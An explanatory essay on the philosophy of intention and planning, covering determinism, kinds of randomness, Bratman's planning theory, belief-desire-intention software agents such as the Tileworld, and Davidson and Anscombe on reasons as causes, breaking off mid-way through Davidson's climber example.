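# Intentions, determinism and randomness in agents that form plans

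## What do intention, plan, determinism and randomness mean?

An intention is a state of being settled on doing something. Philosophers of action study what intentions are and how they relate to what people do. The related debate about free will is about whether someone who acts on an intention really had a choice, given that the act also has causes that predate the person's birth. Neuroscientists, zoologists and, more recently, researchers who work on language models have run experiments on both subjects. Writers in these fields use the same few words in different ways, and one ordinary example is enough to define most of them.

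On Monday, Ruth has a desire to see her sister at the weekend. She believes that the 9.15 train on Friday would get her there, and that the coach would be cheaper but arrive much later. She weighs the two options, and this reasoning about what to do, aimed at a decision, is called deliberation. She decides on the train, books a seat, and from then on intends to take it. Her desire and beliefs alone would not have been enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of someone who wants clean teeth and believes that this requires a trip to the dentist, but makes no move to go until she intends to. Michael Bratman based a theory of planning on this difference between intending to do something and merely having a desire and beliefs that favour it.

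Between Monday and Friday Ruth has a distal intention, an intention to act later. On the platform, with the doors open, she has a proximal one, an intention to board now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) draws a similar distinction between prospective intention and intention in action, which philosophers often credit to John Searle. Either kind can occur without the other. People wave to a friend intentionally without having planned to, and a reviewer can intend to write a review of a book she has not yet opened. Ruth's distal intention also leads her to form others, such as intentions to pack on Thursday and to leave the house by half past eight. A plan is an end together with the means, which the agent fills in over time. On Monday much of Ruth's plan can still be undecided, including which bus she will catch to the station.

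An intention differs from a forecast, although the same words can express both. Ruth tells a colleague "I'm going to be on the 9.15", and the colleague, who knows her, replies "You're going to miss it". Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) distinguishes such remarks by how the speakers would justify them. Ruth would give a reason for going, while her colleague would give evidence that she will miss it.

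Anscombe began her book with three uses of the word "intention" that are easy to confuse. On Tuesday Ruth *intends to* board Friday's train. On Friday she boards it *intentionally*, and she does so *with the intention of* seeing her sister. Whether an act is intentional depends on how one describes it. In a stock example of Donald Davidson's, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and thereby alerts a burglar he doesn't know is there. On Davidson's view, the man has performed one action, which is intentional under the first two descriptions but not the third. On Anscombe's test, an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. An agent who answers "I didn't know I was doing that" denies that the question applies.

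It is harder to say whether people bring about foreseen side effects intentionally. Anscombe imagined a man who pumps water into a house's supply, knows that it will poison the people inside, and says that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. She held that this answer is not the kind that marks an action as intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a nearly identical case and takes the opposite view, that the man poisons the household intentionally even though he does not intend to. If that is right, people do more things intentionally than they intend to do, and findings about intentional action do not automatically apply to intentions, or the reverse.

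### Determinism and its neighbours

Determinism is a thesis about the whole world. On the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, it is true if and only if the way things are at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes the way things go from then on. "Fixes" here means logical entailment. Let $S_t$ be a complete description of the world at time $t$, and $L$ the laws. Then determinism holds when, for every later time $t'$,

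$$S_t \wedge L \models S_{t'}.$$

The description has to cover everything, because influences can come from far away. Suppose Ruth stays out a few minutes longer than she meant to on Thursday night because Sirius is bright. The light she saw was still outside the solar system a month earlier, so even a perfect description of the solar system at that time would not have entailed how long she stayed.

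Indeterminism is the view that, at some times, more than one future is possible given the past and the laws of nature. Determinism would be false even if the only exceptions to it were a few particles that came into existence without cause once in a thousand years, but such exceptions would not reassure anyone who worried about free action.

Determinism is different from fatalism, though people often confuse the two. A fatalist about Ruth's trip on Friday holds that she will be on the 9.15 train whatever she does, even if she never books and oversleeps. Determinism does not imply this, because in a deterministic world the state of things in 1900 leads to Ruth boarding the train through her deliberating, booking and getting up on time.

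Determinism is also stronger than the claim that every event has a cause. Pereboom, in *Free Will*, defines causal determinism as the thesis that every event has causal antecedents "that render it inevitable". If a detector beside a lump of radium rings a bell when an atom decays, whoever put the detector there is among the causes of the ringing. But if the decay is undetermined, nothing made it inevitable that the bell would ring before noon. Many philosophers of science leave the word "cause" out of the definition, partly because everyday causes never quite guarantee their effects. The start of a football match may send a man to the fridge for a beer, but not if the phone rings with terrible news, and the list of such exceptions has no end.

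Determinism is different from predictability. Pierre-Simon de Laplace gave determinism its most famous expression early in the nineteenth century, when he imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature and could calculate the entire future from them. This image confuses what the past fixes with what anyone could work out. Mathematicians have since shown that no intelligence inside a world like ours could have enough computing power for that calculation, and much smaller systems can be unpredictable too. For example, a ball on an ideal, frictionless billiard table with a convex obstacle obeys Newton's laws exactly, but each collision with the obstacle magnifies any small difference in direction. After several collisions, two shots that began almost identically follow very different paths.

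Systems with this sensitivity to their starting point are chaotic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* contains one that a reader can follow by hand, the baker's transformation. Take a point in a square whose sides have length 1. At each step, stretch the square to twice its width and half its height, cut off the right half and stack it on the left. Now write the point's horizontal position in binary:

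$$0.p_1p_2p_3\ldots \;\rightarrow\; 0.p_2p_3p_4\ldots$$

Each step removes the first binary digit of the point's position. The point lies in the left half when its first digit is 0 and in the right half when it is 1, so a record of "left" and "right" over time gives the digits of the starting position in order. For almost every starting position, that record has the statistics of a fair coin, even though no step involves chance. An observer who has measured the starting position to twenty digits can forecast twenty entries but knows nothing about the twenty-first. To forecast twenty more, she would need a measurement about a million times finer.

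A fair die presents the opposite combination. Nobody can predict the next throw, but in 6,000 throws the number of sixes will fall within 60 of 1,000 more than 95% of the time. This long-run predictability holds whether or not each throw is determined. Studies of coin tossing suggest that throws of this kind may well be close to determined, because a coin behaves identically each time when its starting conditions are precisely controlled and outside interference is excluded. Calling a process "stochastic" therefore means only that probabilities describe it, and leaves open whether it is determined.

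### Kinds of randomness

"Random" has at least three meanings. One is physical indeterminism, where the complete state of the world and the laws of nature leave more than one outcome possible. On a common reading of quantum mechanics, the decay of a radium atom is random in this sense.

Randomness can also mean noise that nobody has modelled. A railway company may successfully treat the number of people who miss the 9.15 as random, even though each of them had a reason, such as a flat tyre or a meeting that ran over. Randomness in this sense is relative to what somebody knows. Eagle (2005), in *Randomness is Unpredictability*, proposed understanding randomness in general this way, as a special case of the unpredictability of a process.

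The third is the pseudo-random number. A computer program calculates a sequence of digits from a starting value, called the seed. The sequence passes many statistical tests for randomness, but the same seed always produces the same sequence. One widely used algorithm, the Mersenne twister, has a period of $2^{19937}-1$, so no user will ever see it repeat. Programmers often take the seed from the computer's clock, and the output looks like pure chance to anyone who does not know the seed.

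An outcome can also come about by chance without being haphazard. If you toss a fair coin a thousand times, you will almost certainly get at least one head. A chance process produces that outcome, but it is neither disorderly nor surprising. The philosopher Thomas Icard makes the same point with the mathematical notion of a random object, one that has no short description. A chance process might or might not produce such an object, and there may be ways to obtain one other than by chance. Similarly, if Ruth has booked and packed and has a 99 per cent chance of boarding her train, her boarding is undetermined, but it would be absurd to say that she boards trains at random.

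The philosopher Patrick Suppes thought that in some cases observation could not show which kind of randomness is present. He relied on theorems about processes that fit a deterministic and an indeterministic description equally well, however many observations one makes, and concluded that neither determinists nor indeterminists need fear refutation. John Winnie disputed this conclusion, and the billiard table gives some idea of why one might. A record of which quarter of the table the ball occupies every thirty seconds looks random, but a record of which two-centimetre square it occupies every tenth of a second shows a path. I find Winnie's reply convincing for billiard tables.

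 It helps less with a brain, which nobody can yet observe at whatever grain they like.

### Why physics leaves the question open

Quantum mechanics only partly deserves its reputation for having refuted determinism. Its basic law, the Schrödinger equation, is normally taken to be deterministic. Chance enters, making the theory indeterministic, if something interrupts the process that the equation describes. On the once-standard Copenhagen interpretation, measurement interrupts it by making the system "collapse" into one definite state, with probabilities that physicists can calculate. Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber proposed in 1986 that collapses instead happen spontaneously, with a small probability per unit of time for every particle.

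David Bohm's 1952 theory is deterministic. It gives every particle a definite position at all times and adds an equation that governs how the particle moves. Bohm showed that, given a suitable spread of starting positions, his theory makes the same predictions as the Copenhagen version of quantum mechanics. A serious gap is that it does not yet offer an alternative to the quantum field theories of modern particle physics. Hugh Everett's many-worlds theory is also deterministic. It has no collapse, and every outcome occurs in some world, but an observer confined to one world sees what looks like chance. No experiment has settled whether a deterministic or an indeterministic reading of quantum mechanics is correct.

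Settling whether determinism is true might change less than one would hope. Pereboom points out that indeterminism among particles could almost disappear at the scale of neurons, much as it does at the scale of bridges. If everything people do were 99.9 per cent probable given its causes, determinism would be false, but the difference would hardly matter in practice.

### The two worries

"Free will" has several senses. The two that dominate the debate are the ability either to act or to refrain, and the control over one's acts that moral responsibility requires. Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true, and incompatibilism is the view that it cannot. Libertarianism, which is unrelated to the political view of the same name, combines incompatibilism with the claim that we have free will, so its defenders must hold that determinism is false.

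Citizendium's *Determinism* reproduces a short argument by Peter van Inwagen. If determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and past events. Neither the laws nor what happened before we were born is up to us, so their consequences, including our present acts, are not up to us either. This argument threatens Ruth's leeway, her ability to do more than one thing in the circumstances. She compared the train with the coach as though both were open to her, but if the argument is sound, only one of them was.

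Determinism may well be false, but freedom is hard to explain in that case too. Hume even argued that freedom requires something like determinism, at least the principle that the same cause has the same effect. Suppose that Ruth's boarding is undetermined until she steps forward. Then her love for her sister, her deliberation on Monday, the ticket in her pocket and her intention to board could all have been the same, and she might still have turned round and gone home. Nothing about her explains why she boarded instead, so her boarding looks like a matter of chance, and it is hard to see how she could have controlled it. Philosophers call this the luck objection.

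## What does an intention add to beliefs and desires?

In the train example, Ruth's intention to board appeared as a separate item alongside her love for her sister and her beliefs about the timetable. In 1963 Donald Davidson thought that no separate item was needed. On his early view, saying that Ruth steps onto the train "with the intention of" seeing her sister redescribes her action by mentioning her reason for it, and does not name a state she is in. Davidson called this kind of reason a primary reason. It consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. Ruth wants to do things that will get her to her sister, and she believes that boarding is one of them.

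This account works for Friday but not for Tuesday, when Ruth intends to go but is at work and doing nothing about her trip, so there is no action to redescribe. Davidson came to accept this, and in 1978 he argued that if a state of intending exists on Tuesday, there is no reason to deny that the same state is present when she boards. He now defined an intention as an "all-out" judgement that the action is desirable. "The coach is better as far as money goes" is not all-out, because it is based on only some considerations. He added that the action must be consistent with the person's beliefs, so nobody can intend to do what they think is impossible.

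Michael Bratman objected that people can choose between options when they know that neither is better. Suppose two buses leave Ruth's street for the station at the same time, cost the same and take equally long. If intending to take the number 12 means judging it the better bus, she can't intend to take it. She is stuck like Buridan's ass, which in an old philosophical example cannot choose between two identical bales of hay. If Davidson weakened the judgement to "no worse than the alternatives", it would be true of both buses, and Ruth could rationally intend to take each of them while knowing that she can't take both.

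Eugene Chislenko has defended Davidson here. He argues that Ruth can drift, without intending anything, until she happens to be nearer one bus stop, which makes that bus the better choice. This may work for buses, but it doesn't help someone choosing between a career in law and one in music who finds neither better, and would still find neither better if the law firm raised its offer slightly.

People can also intend to act against their own judgement. A smoker can conclude that she ought to quit and decide to carry on. Davidson replied that she judges quitting better "all things considered" but makes the unconditional judgement in favour of smoking. Few philosophers have found this convincing, since people seem able to act against any judgement they make. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, philosophers of action now widely think that intentions do not reduce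 to desires and beliefs, although a few still defend the reduction.

### Why limited agents need plans

Once Ruth has picked the number 12, the question of which bus to take is closed, even though she made no new judgement about the buses. Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) explains why people need states that close questions in this way. An agent with unlimited computing power could work out at every instant which available act had the highest expected value. Real agents need time to do this, and *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) points out that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine its assumptions. Ruth cannot compare the train with the coach every minute from Monday to Friday and also do her job. Deciding before Friday morning also helps, because a warm bed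 may distort her judgement then and her sister needs to know when to meet her.

Bratman's *Rational Planning Agency* describes prior plans as settling practical questions, so that they pose problems about means and filter the possible solutions. Ruth's plan requires her to work out how to reach the station by ten past nine. It also filters her options, so if a colleague proposes a breakfast meeting on Friday, she can decline without weighing it against the trip. Plans also resist reconsideration, so she does not reopen the matter whenever she sees a coach. She can also assume she will be away when making other decisions, such as how to answer a friend who invites her to dinner on Saturday.

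Intentions have to be consistent with each other in a way that desires, even very strong ones, do not. Ruth can rationally want to visit her sister this weekend and also want to spend the whole weekend gardening, but it would be irrational for her to intend to do both.

Bratman describes what has gone wrong as a breach of a norm. An agent's plans should be consistent, which means roughly that she could carry them all out together if her beliefs were true. They should be means-end coherent, which means that as time passes she must fill in the steps she believes her ends now require. They should also be stable, which means that she should not abandon or reconsider them too readily.

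None of this requires a complete plan. Leaving details open is usually sensible because nobody knows the future in detail. Ruth isn't incoherent on Monday for not having chosen a bus, but she is if she still hasn't chosen one on Friday when the last suitable bus is about to leave. The amount of detail in a plan also affects which other plans it is consistent with. In an example from Bratman and colleagues, a plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not with a plan that leaves the payment method open, since one could pay by credit card.

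Bratman used the consistency norm to argue that people can do something intentionally without intending to do that very thing. Imagine someone who plays two linked video games at once, one with each hand, and knows that hitting either target will end both games. She tries for both targets and hits the left one intentionally. If she had intended to hit it, she would presumably have intended to hit the right one too, which would violate the norm because she knew she couldn't hit both. Bratman concluded that she intended only to *try* for each target. Hugh McCann objected that this adds extra states that look much like intentions, and that it is simpler to say she intended to hit both targets and that the norm allows exceptions.

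### Do plans create reasons out of nothing?

Suppose the coach is the slightly worse option overall, but Ruth decides to take it anyway. If her decision counts as a new reason to take the coach, it might tip the balance, so that she ought to take the coach merely because she made a poor decision. Bratman called this bootstrapping, and to avoid it he denied that intentions serve as additional reasons in deliberation.

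Treating intentions as reasons would also make them too weak. If Ruth's intention to visit her sister were one reason among many, other reasons could outweigh it, and she could reasonably not arrange her journey while still intending to go. That seems like a mistake whatever her other reasons are.

John Broome proposed a way to state the norm that avoids both problems, and Bratman later adopted it. Let $E$ be an end and $M$ a means. Rationality then requires that

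$$\neg\,(\text{Ruth intends } E \;\wedge\; \text{she believes } E \text{ requires her to intend } M \;\wedge\; \text{she does not intend } M).$$

The norm forbids intending an end without intending the means to it. Ruth can comply either by intending the means or by giving up the end, so a foolish plan does not give her a reason to carry it out.

In 1987 Bratman defended the norm on pragmatic grounds, arguing that people who reason this way get more of what they want in the long run. Critics replied that if the usefulness of the habit justifies each act that follows from it, the bootstrapping problem returns; if it doesn't, the theory sometimes recommends irrational reasoning because the habit behind it is useful. Bratman has since argued that consistency and coherence are also part of governing oneself, which is valuable apart from its results. Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny think that there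 are no such norms, only the ordinary reasons for doing one thing or another. Even if they are right about what planners ought to do, Bratman's description of how planning works could still be correct.

### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka published a related puzzle in 1983. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable device will detect whether you have the intention, and if you do, the money will be in your account in the morning, hours before you would drink. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money. The rules exclude tricks such as hypnosis or a contract that penalises you for not drinking.

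In Kavka's toxin puzzle, you win a million dollars if tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. Many people would drink it for that much money, but by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. If you realise this tonight, you expect that you won't drink, and then it is hard to see how you could intend to. Kavka concluded that we can't form intentions at will just because we would benefit from having them, since we need reasons for the act itself.

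This is awkward for a theory on which planners should be stable. Nothing unexpected happens between midnight and the afternoon, so if you did form the intention, you would seem to have no reason to reconsider it. David Gauthier suggested that you should go through with it, because intending and then drinking leaves you better off than never having intended to drink. Bratman disagreed, because by the afternoon you can't change the past, and drinking is plainly the worse of the options you still have. A rational planner can foresee this and therefore can't reach the intention by deliberating. I think Bratman is right about the toxin, but his answer means that stability can't simply consist in keeping to a plan until you learn something unexpected.

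### Could an intention be a belief?

Some philosophers agree that wanting is not enough for intending, and think that intending also requires a belief about what one will do. This fits how people talk. Ruth expresses her intention by saying "I'm going to be on the 9.15", and Paul Grice noticed that it sounds odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not". Gilbert Harman came to hold that an intention is a belief about what one is doing or will do, with the power to guide action through practical reasoning. In David Velleman's early version, an intention is an expectation that brings about its own fulfilment, because people want to know what they are doing and so tend to do what they expect themselves to do.

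The view neatly explains why intentions should be consistent with each other. If Ruth intended to take both buses, she would believe that she would take both and also that this was impossible, and inconsistent beliefs are irrational for reasons unrelated to planning. Means-end coherence is harder to explain. If Ruth believes that she will see her sister and that she must catch the train to do so, consistency only requires her to believe that she will catch it. She could believe this without intending to catch it, for example because she expects a neighbour to drag her to the station.

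Velleman's version has a problem of its own, which Bratman called promiscuity. If people are generally motivated to fulfil their expectations, someone who expects to trip over a step should be motivated to trip.

The main objection is that people normally ought to believe what their evidence supports, and before Ruth decides on Monday, she may have no more evidence that she will take the train than that she will take the coach. If deciding means coming to believe that she will take the train, she adopts that belief without prior evidence, which Grice described as "licensed wishful thinking". Harman and Velleman reply that adopting a belief is harmless if you know that it will be true once you hold it and that you will then have evidence for it. Ruth knows that she usually does what she decides to do. But critics point out that the same reasoning would seem to allow a person at the edge of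 a chasm to believe she can jump it when she has no evidence that she can, but knows that believing it would ensure success.

Anscombe thought that intentions and ordinary beliefs differ in what counts as a mistake. If Ruth says she will be on the 9.15 train and then stays in bed, the mistake is in what she did, whereas a colleague who predicted that she would catch it made a mistake in judgement.

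People also seem to intend things that they don't believe they will do. A forgetful man intends to post his bills on the way to work but, knowing his record, doesn't believe that he will. Defenders of the belief view can say that he intends only to *try*, although he may not be confident that he will remember to try either. Kieran Setiya suggests that forming an intention at least makes a person more confident that he will do what he intends. This is consistent with the forgetful man's case, but it is a much weaker claim than that intentions are beliefs.

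### How the theory became software

Cariani notes in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that someone building an artificial agent hardly needs to settle whether intentions reduce to beliefs and desires, as long as plans and desires do different jobs in the design. Programs in which they do are called belief-desire-intention (BDI) programs, and the three words are labels for stored data. *Planning Agents* names the Procedural Reasoning System, which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky described in 1987, as the first to be implemented.

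The 1988 design by Bratman and colleagues stores a library of recipes for getting things done, in addition to beliefs, desires and adopted plans. One component proposes ways to complete unfinished plans, while another proposes options in response to changes in the surroundings. A filter removes any option that conflicts with the existing plans. A deliberation procedure then weighs the remaining options and adds the one it selects to the plans. Because the filter is meant to save computation, it has to use little itself. It might, for example, only check whether a proposed action overlaps in time with one already planned.

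Anand Rao and Georgeff published a simple control loop for such agents in 1995. The program repeats these steps:

1. List the options that recent events have made available.
2. Deliberate, that is, select some of those options.
3. Add the selected options to the stored intentions.
4. Carry out the next step of an intention.
5. Read in any new events.
6. Delete goals and intentions that have succeeded.
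7. Delete those that have become impossible.

Suppose the program controls a robot that delivers post in an office. A letter arrives for a room upstairs, and the program lists the stairs and the lift as routes, selects the lift and sends the robot towards it. A sensor then reports that the lift is out of order. The program deletes the intention to use the lift but keeps the goal of delivering the letter, so on the next pass it lists the stairs again. If the lift had worked, the program would have kept the intention from one pass to the next without comparing the lift with the stairs again.

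Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque tried to capture this kind of persistence in logic in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). They defined a persistent goal as follows, for an agent $x$ and a state of affairs $p$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{P-GOAL}(x,p) \equiv\; & \text{GOAL}(x,\text{LATER}\,p) \;\wedge\; \text{BEL}(x,\neg p) \\
& \wedge\; \text{BEFORE}\big(\text{BEL}(x,p)\vee\text{BEL}(x,\Box\neg p),\; \neg\text{GOAL}(x,\text{LATER}\,p)\big)
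\end{aligned}
$$

In words, the agent has the goal that $p$ will be true later and believes that $p$ is not true now. Before giving up the goal, the agent must come to believe either that $p$ is true or that it never will be. ($\Box\neg p$ means that $p$ is false from now on.) Roughly, an agent intends an action when it has the persistent goal of having done the action and having believed, just before doing it, that it was about to do it. The belief condition means that doing the action by accident does not fulfill the intention.

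On this definition, an intention consists only of beliefs and goals, but it restricts when the agent may drop a goal. The restriction also distinguishes intended results from expected side effects. For example, Ruth believes that the journey will tire her, but if she learned that it wouldn't, she would not look for another way to get tired.

The definition makes agents too stubborn. If Ruth's sister said she would be abroad that weekend, Ruth would have to keep the goal of taking the 9.15, because she could still take it. Cohen and Levesque therefore added a version that ties the goal to a further condition, such as her sister's being at home, and lets the agent drop the goal if it comes to believe that the condition is false. But an agent can usually reconsider a plan that is still achievable and still has a point, and the definition doesn't specify when it should.

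### Bold and cautious agents

In the 1988 design, certain options trigger a mechanism called the filter override, which makes the program weigh them even though they conflict with an existing plan. Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when a conflicting option triggers the override, and bold when it doesn't. They illustrate both with Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a blank screen and takes a new picture tube along.

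| What Rosie finds | Does Rosie reconsider? | Which option is better? | Does the policy pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contrast is at zero | Yes | Turning it up, by a long way | Yes |
| The old tube is repairable | Yes | Repair, but only slightly | No, the comparison costs more than it saves |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Yes | Replacement, as planned | No |
| There is a spare tube of another type | No | The tube Rosie brought | Yes |
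| There is a slightly better spare, and comparing is easy | No | The spare | No |
| There is a slightly better spare, but comparing would hold up important work | No | The spare | Yes |

In the last case, Rosie installs the inferior tube and still does the right thing. No setting of the override works in every case, because making Rosie less likely to reconsider pointlessly also makes the robot more likely to miss a worthwhile change.

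Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, built a simulation in which researchers could vary both the agent and its surroundings. The Tileworld is a grid with obstacles, loose tiles and holes. The agent scores points by pushing tiles into holes, and new holes appear as it works. One way for it to choose a target is to go for the hole with the most points. Another is to calculate

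$$LV(h)=\frac{\text{score}(h)}{\text{dist}(a,h)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}2\,\text{dist}(h,t_i)},$$

where $a$ is the agent, $h$ is a hole that needs $n$ tiles, and $t_i$ are the tiles. For example, a 20-point hole ten steps away that needs one tile from ten steps beyond it has a value of $20/(10+20)\approx0.67$. A 12-point hole four steps away that needs two tiles, each two steps from it, has a value of $12/(4+4+4)=1$. So the agent should go for the hole with fewer points. The override in this program is a single number, $v$. The agent reconsiders when a new hole is worth more than its current target by over $v$ points, and a low enough $v$ makes it consider everything.

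Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, ran experiments in a simpler Tileworld and replaced the override with a schedule for deliberation. Their cautious agent deliberated again at every tick, their bold agent only after completing its current plan, and a third kind after a fixed number of ticks. They also varied how fast the world changed. According to Cariani's summary, the bold agent did better in slow worlds, since it wasted no time reopening questions whose answers had not changed, and the cautious agent did best in very fast worlds.

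### When does it pay to think again?

A little arithmetic helps to explain this pattern. Let $p$ be the chance that something has changed which would make a different plan better, $g$ the gain from switching if so, and $c$ the cost of thinking. Reconsidering pays, on average, when

$$p\times g>c.$$

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that Rosie's blank screen has a trivial cause. Finding that cause would save 40 minutes, and checking for it takes one minute. The expected saving is 4 minutes, which is more than the check takes, so Rosie should check. Now suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that repairing the tube is better than replacing it. Repair would save 10 minutes in that case, but working out which option is better takes 8 minutes. The expected saving is 3 minutes, which is less than the time needed to decide, so Rosie should just replace the tube.

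In a changing world, $p$ grows with the time since the agent last thought. If a relevant change has probability $r$ at each step, the chance of at least one in $k$ steps is $1-(1-r)^k$. If switching saves 6 steps and thinking takes 2, reconsidering is worthwhile only when $p$ exceeds one third. That first happens after 41 steps in a slow world with $r=0.01$, and after two in a fast world with $r=0.2$. Once $r$ exceeds one third, reconsidering is worthwhile after every step, which is how often the cautious agent does it. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why boldness works better in slow worlds than in very fast ones, where caution is better.

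An agent that had to estimate $p$ and $g$ carefully each time would use up the effort it hoped to save. Cariani makes a related point that if the override could predict perfectly what deliberation would recommend, the agent would have no use for deliberation. He therefore proposes that an agent reconsider when a conflicting option is good enough in some respect that the agent can check with almost no effort. His example is someone who has booked a trip to New York to see a musical when a favourite artist announces a concert near home. Seeing the artist's name is enough reason to reconsider, before any comparison of the two weekends. Bratman thinks that people mostly rely on habits here too, and that a habit is reasonable if it serves them well over time.

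None of these programs needs an undetermined event. If a pseudo-random generator places the holes in a Tileworld, a program with fixed rules that is restarted with the same seed and settings will meet the same holes, adopt the same plans and reconsider them at the same moments. Its stored plans still raise the question of how to carry them out, rule out options and persist until something triggers a review. A deterministic system can therefore have states that play the roles Bratman assigned to intentions. If playing those roles is enough to make a state an intention, even a Tileworld agent has a few simple intentions. But a philosopher may hold that having intentions requires something more, such as understanding what one's plans are about.

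## Can causes explain why an agent acts for a purpose?

People also describe a thermostat in terms of a purpose, though it is simpler than any Tileworld agent. Someone sets it to 20 degrees, and it switches the heating on whenever the room is colder than that, so the heating runs for longer if a window is open. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, argued that purpose is a useful scientific concept that applies to some machines as well as to animals. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

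Rosenblueth and colleagues called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else. A target-seeking torpedo's behaviour fits this definition, but a clock's does not, because its hands move in an orderly way without heading for any final condition. The torpedo works by negative feedback, in which the gap between its course and its target controls what it does next, in whichever direction narrows the gap. In the thermostat, the gap is 20 degrees minus the room temperature. When feedback overcorrects, a machine swings further and further to each side and misses its goal. Similarly, a patient with a damaged cerebellum who lifts a glass of water spills it because the hand swings more widely as the glass nears the mouth.

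A purposeful system can be entirely deterministic, because feedback lets present conditions steer it towards its goal. The heating, for example, comes on because of how cold the room is now. Scientists had distrusted explanations based on goals because a goal lies in the future, so these explanations seemed to require the future to cause the present.

The essay considered only how an object's output relates to its input, and deliberately ignored what goes on inside the object. This makes the account very broad. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, noted that even a still object exhibits "behaviour" on the essay's definition if the things around it move. The account also leaves out reasons. Suppose two neighbours go away in January and each set the thermostat to 12 degrees, one to stop the pipes from freezing and the other to keep a cat warm. The two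 thermostats behave identically, so studying how the heating responds to the cold will not reveal which neighbour had which reason.

### Having a reason and acting on it

In the mid-twentieth century, many philosophers thought that reasons could not be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they held that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" does not give a cause of his kneeling. On their view, the explanation only lets us see the kneeling as part of a proposal.

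Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, reprinted the 1963 paper that overturned this consensus. Its main argument starts from the fact that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose you poison Charles, who is in pain, and you want both to spare him the pain and to get him out of the way. Either desire, together with the belief that the poison will work, would make sense of the act, but you may have done it only because you wanted him out of the way. Since both desires fit the act equally well, fit can't distinguish the one you acted on. Davidson proposed that the desire you acted on is the one that caused the act, and he challenged anyone who disagreed to explain the word "because" in some other way.

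The causal theory of action, as it is now called, holds that an action is intentional because suitable mental states cause it. Early opponents objected that a cause must be logically independent of its effect, and that wanting to signal a turn is not logically independent of intentionally signalling one. Davidson answered that logical connections hold between descriptions of events, while causation holds between the events themselves. For example, calling a burn "sunburn" implies that the sun caused it, but the sun's heat and the burn are still cause and effect.

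Another objection was that causes require laws, and there is no law that people who want someone out of the way will poison him. Davidson agreed that there is no such law. But a hurricane reported on page 5 of one newspaper may have caused a catastrophe reported on page 13 of another, and nobody would look for a law connecting events reported on those pages. The law that covers the case uses other concepts, which for actions may be neurological or physical. We can know that a rock broke a window without knowing the law that covers it.

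### Anscombe's "Why?"

Anscombe's test for intentional action, whether a certain question "Why?" applies to it, leads to a different kind of explanation. If we ask why her man at the pump is moving his arm up and down, the answer is that he is operating a pump. He is doing that to fill the house's water supply, and he is filling the supply to poison the people inside, which he hopes will bring about world peace. Each answer describes what he is doing more broadly, and together they give the order of means and ends in which he understands it. None of them mentions an event in his mind that came before the movement and caused it.

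The man knows this order without watching himself, just as someone writing on a blackboard knows what she is writing without looking, although everyone else in the room has to look. Anscombe called this practical knowledge and, borrowing a phrase from Aquinas, described it as "the cause of what it understands". On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, she meant at least that the agent's understanding makes the movement the action it is, much as the rules of chess make moving two pieces of wood castling.

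Agents probably don't always have this knowledge. In Davidson's example, a man presses hard as he writes on a stack of carbon paper, hoping to make ten copies. If he succeeds, he makes ten copies intentionally, though he doesn't know while writing that he is doing so. Still, Hunter argues in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge* that, contrary to their reputations, the two philosophers held very similar views about agents' awareness of what they do, and differed over whether reasons are psychological states that cause actions.

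Anscombe's question may not pick out the reason for which you poisoned Charles. You would answer "to spare him pain", perhaps sincerely, but Davidson pointed out that people make mistakes about their reasons, especially when one motive is more flattering than the other. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which participants explained their behaviour by reasons that could not have been the real ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the review had serious methodological problems and that Nisbett and Wilson did not conclude that reasons are never causes. For Davidson's purposes, it is enough that such an answer can be wrong, because something other than the answer must then make it wrong.

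Some philosophers who explain actions by goals rather than causes have suggested what makes it true that an agent acted for one reason and not another. Guido Löhrer and Scott Sehon describe Mary, who eats asparagus that is both healthy and delicious. If she would have eaten it even if it had tasted bad, but not if it had been unhealthy, then she ate it for her health. They hold that facts of this kind belong to the structure of purposive action and do not depend on causes. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* makes the related objection that causal theorists, to explain why someone acts on one reason rather than another, have to add that one reason was motivationally stronger, and that their opponents can use the notion of strength too.

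These replies weaken Davidson's claim that only causes could explain why an agent acts for a purpose. But Mary's case also suggests that we can test a claim about her reasons by changing one feature of the asparagus, keeping the others the same, and seeing whether she still eats it. Scientists test for causes the same way, so it is not obvious what someone would still be denying by saying that her concern for her health did not cause her to eat.

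### The climber who lets go

In 1973 Davidson described a difficulty for his own theory. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. This thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. His desire and belief would rationalise letting go, and they cause his grip to loosen, but he does not let go intentionally.

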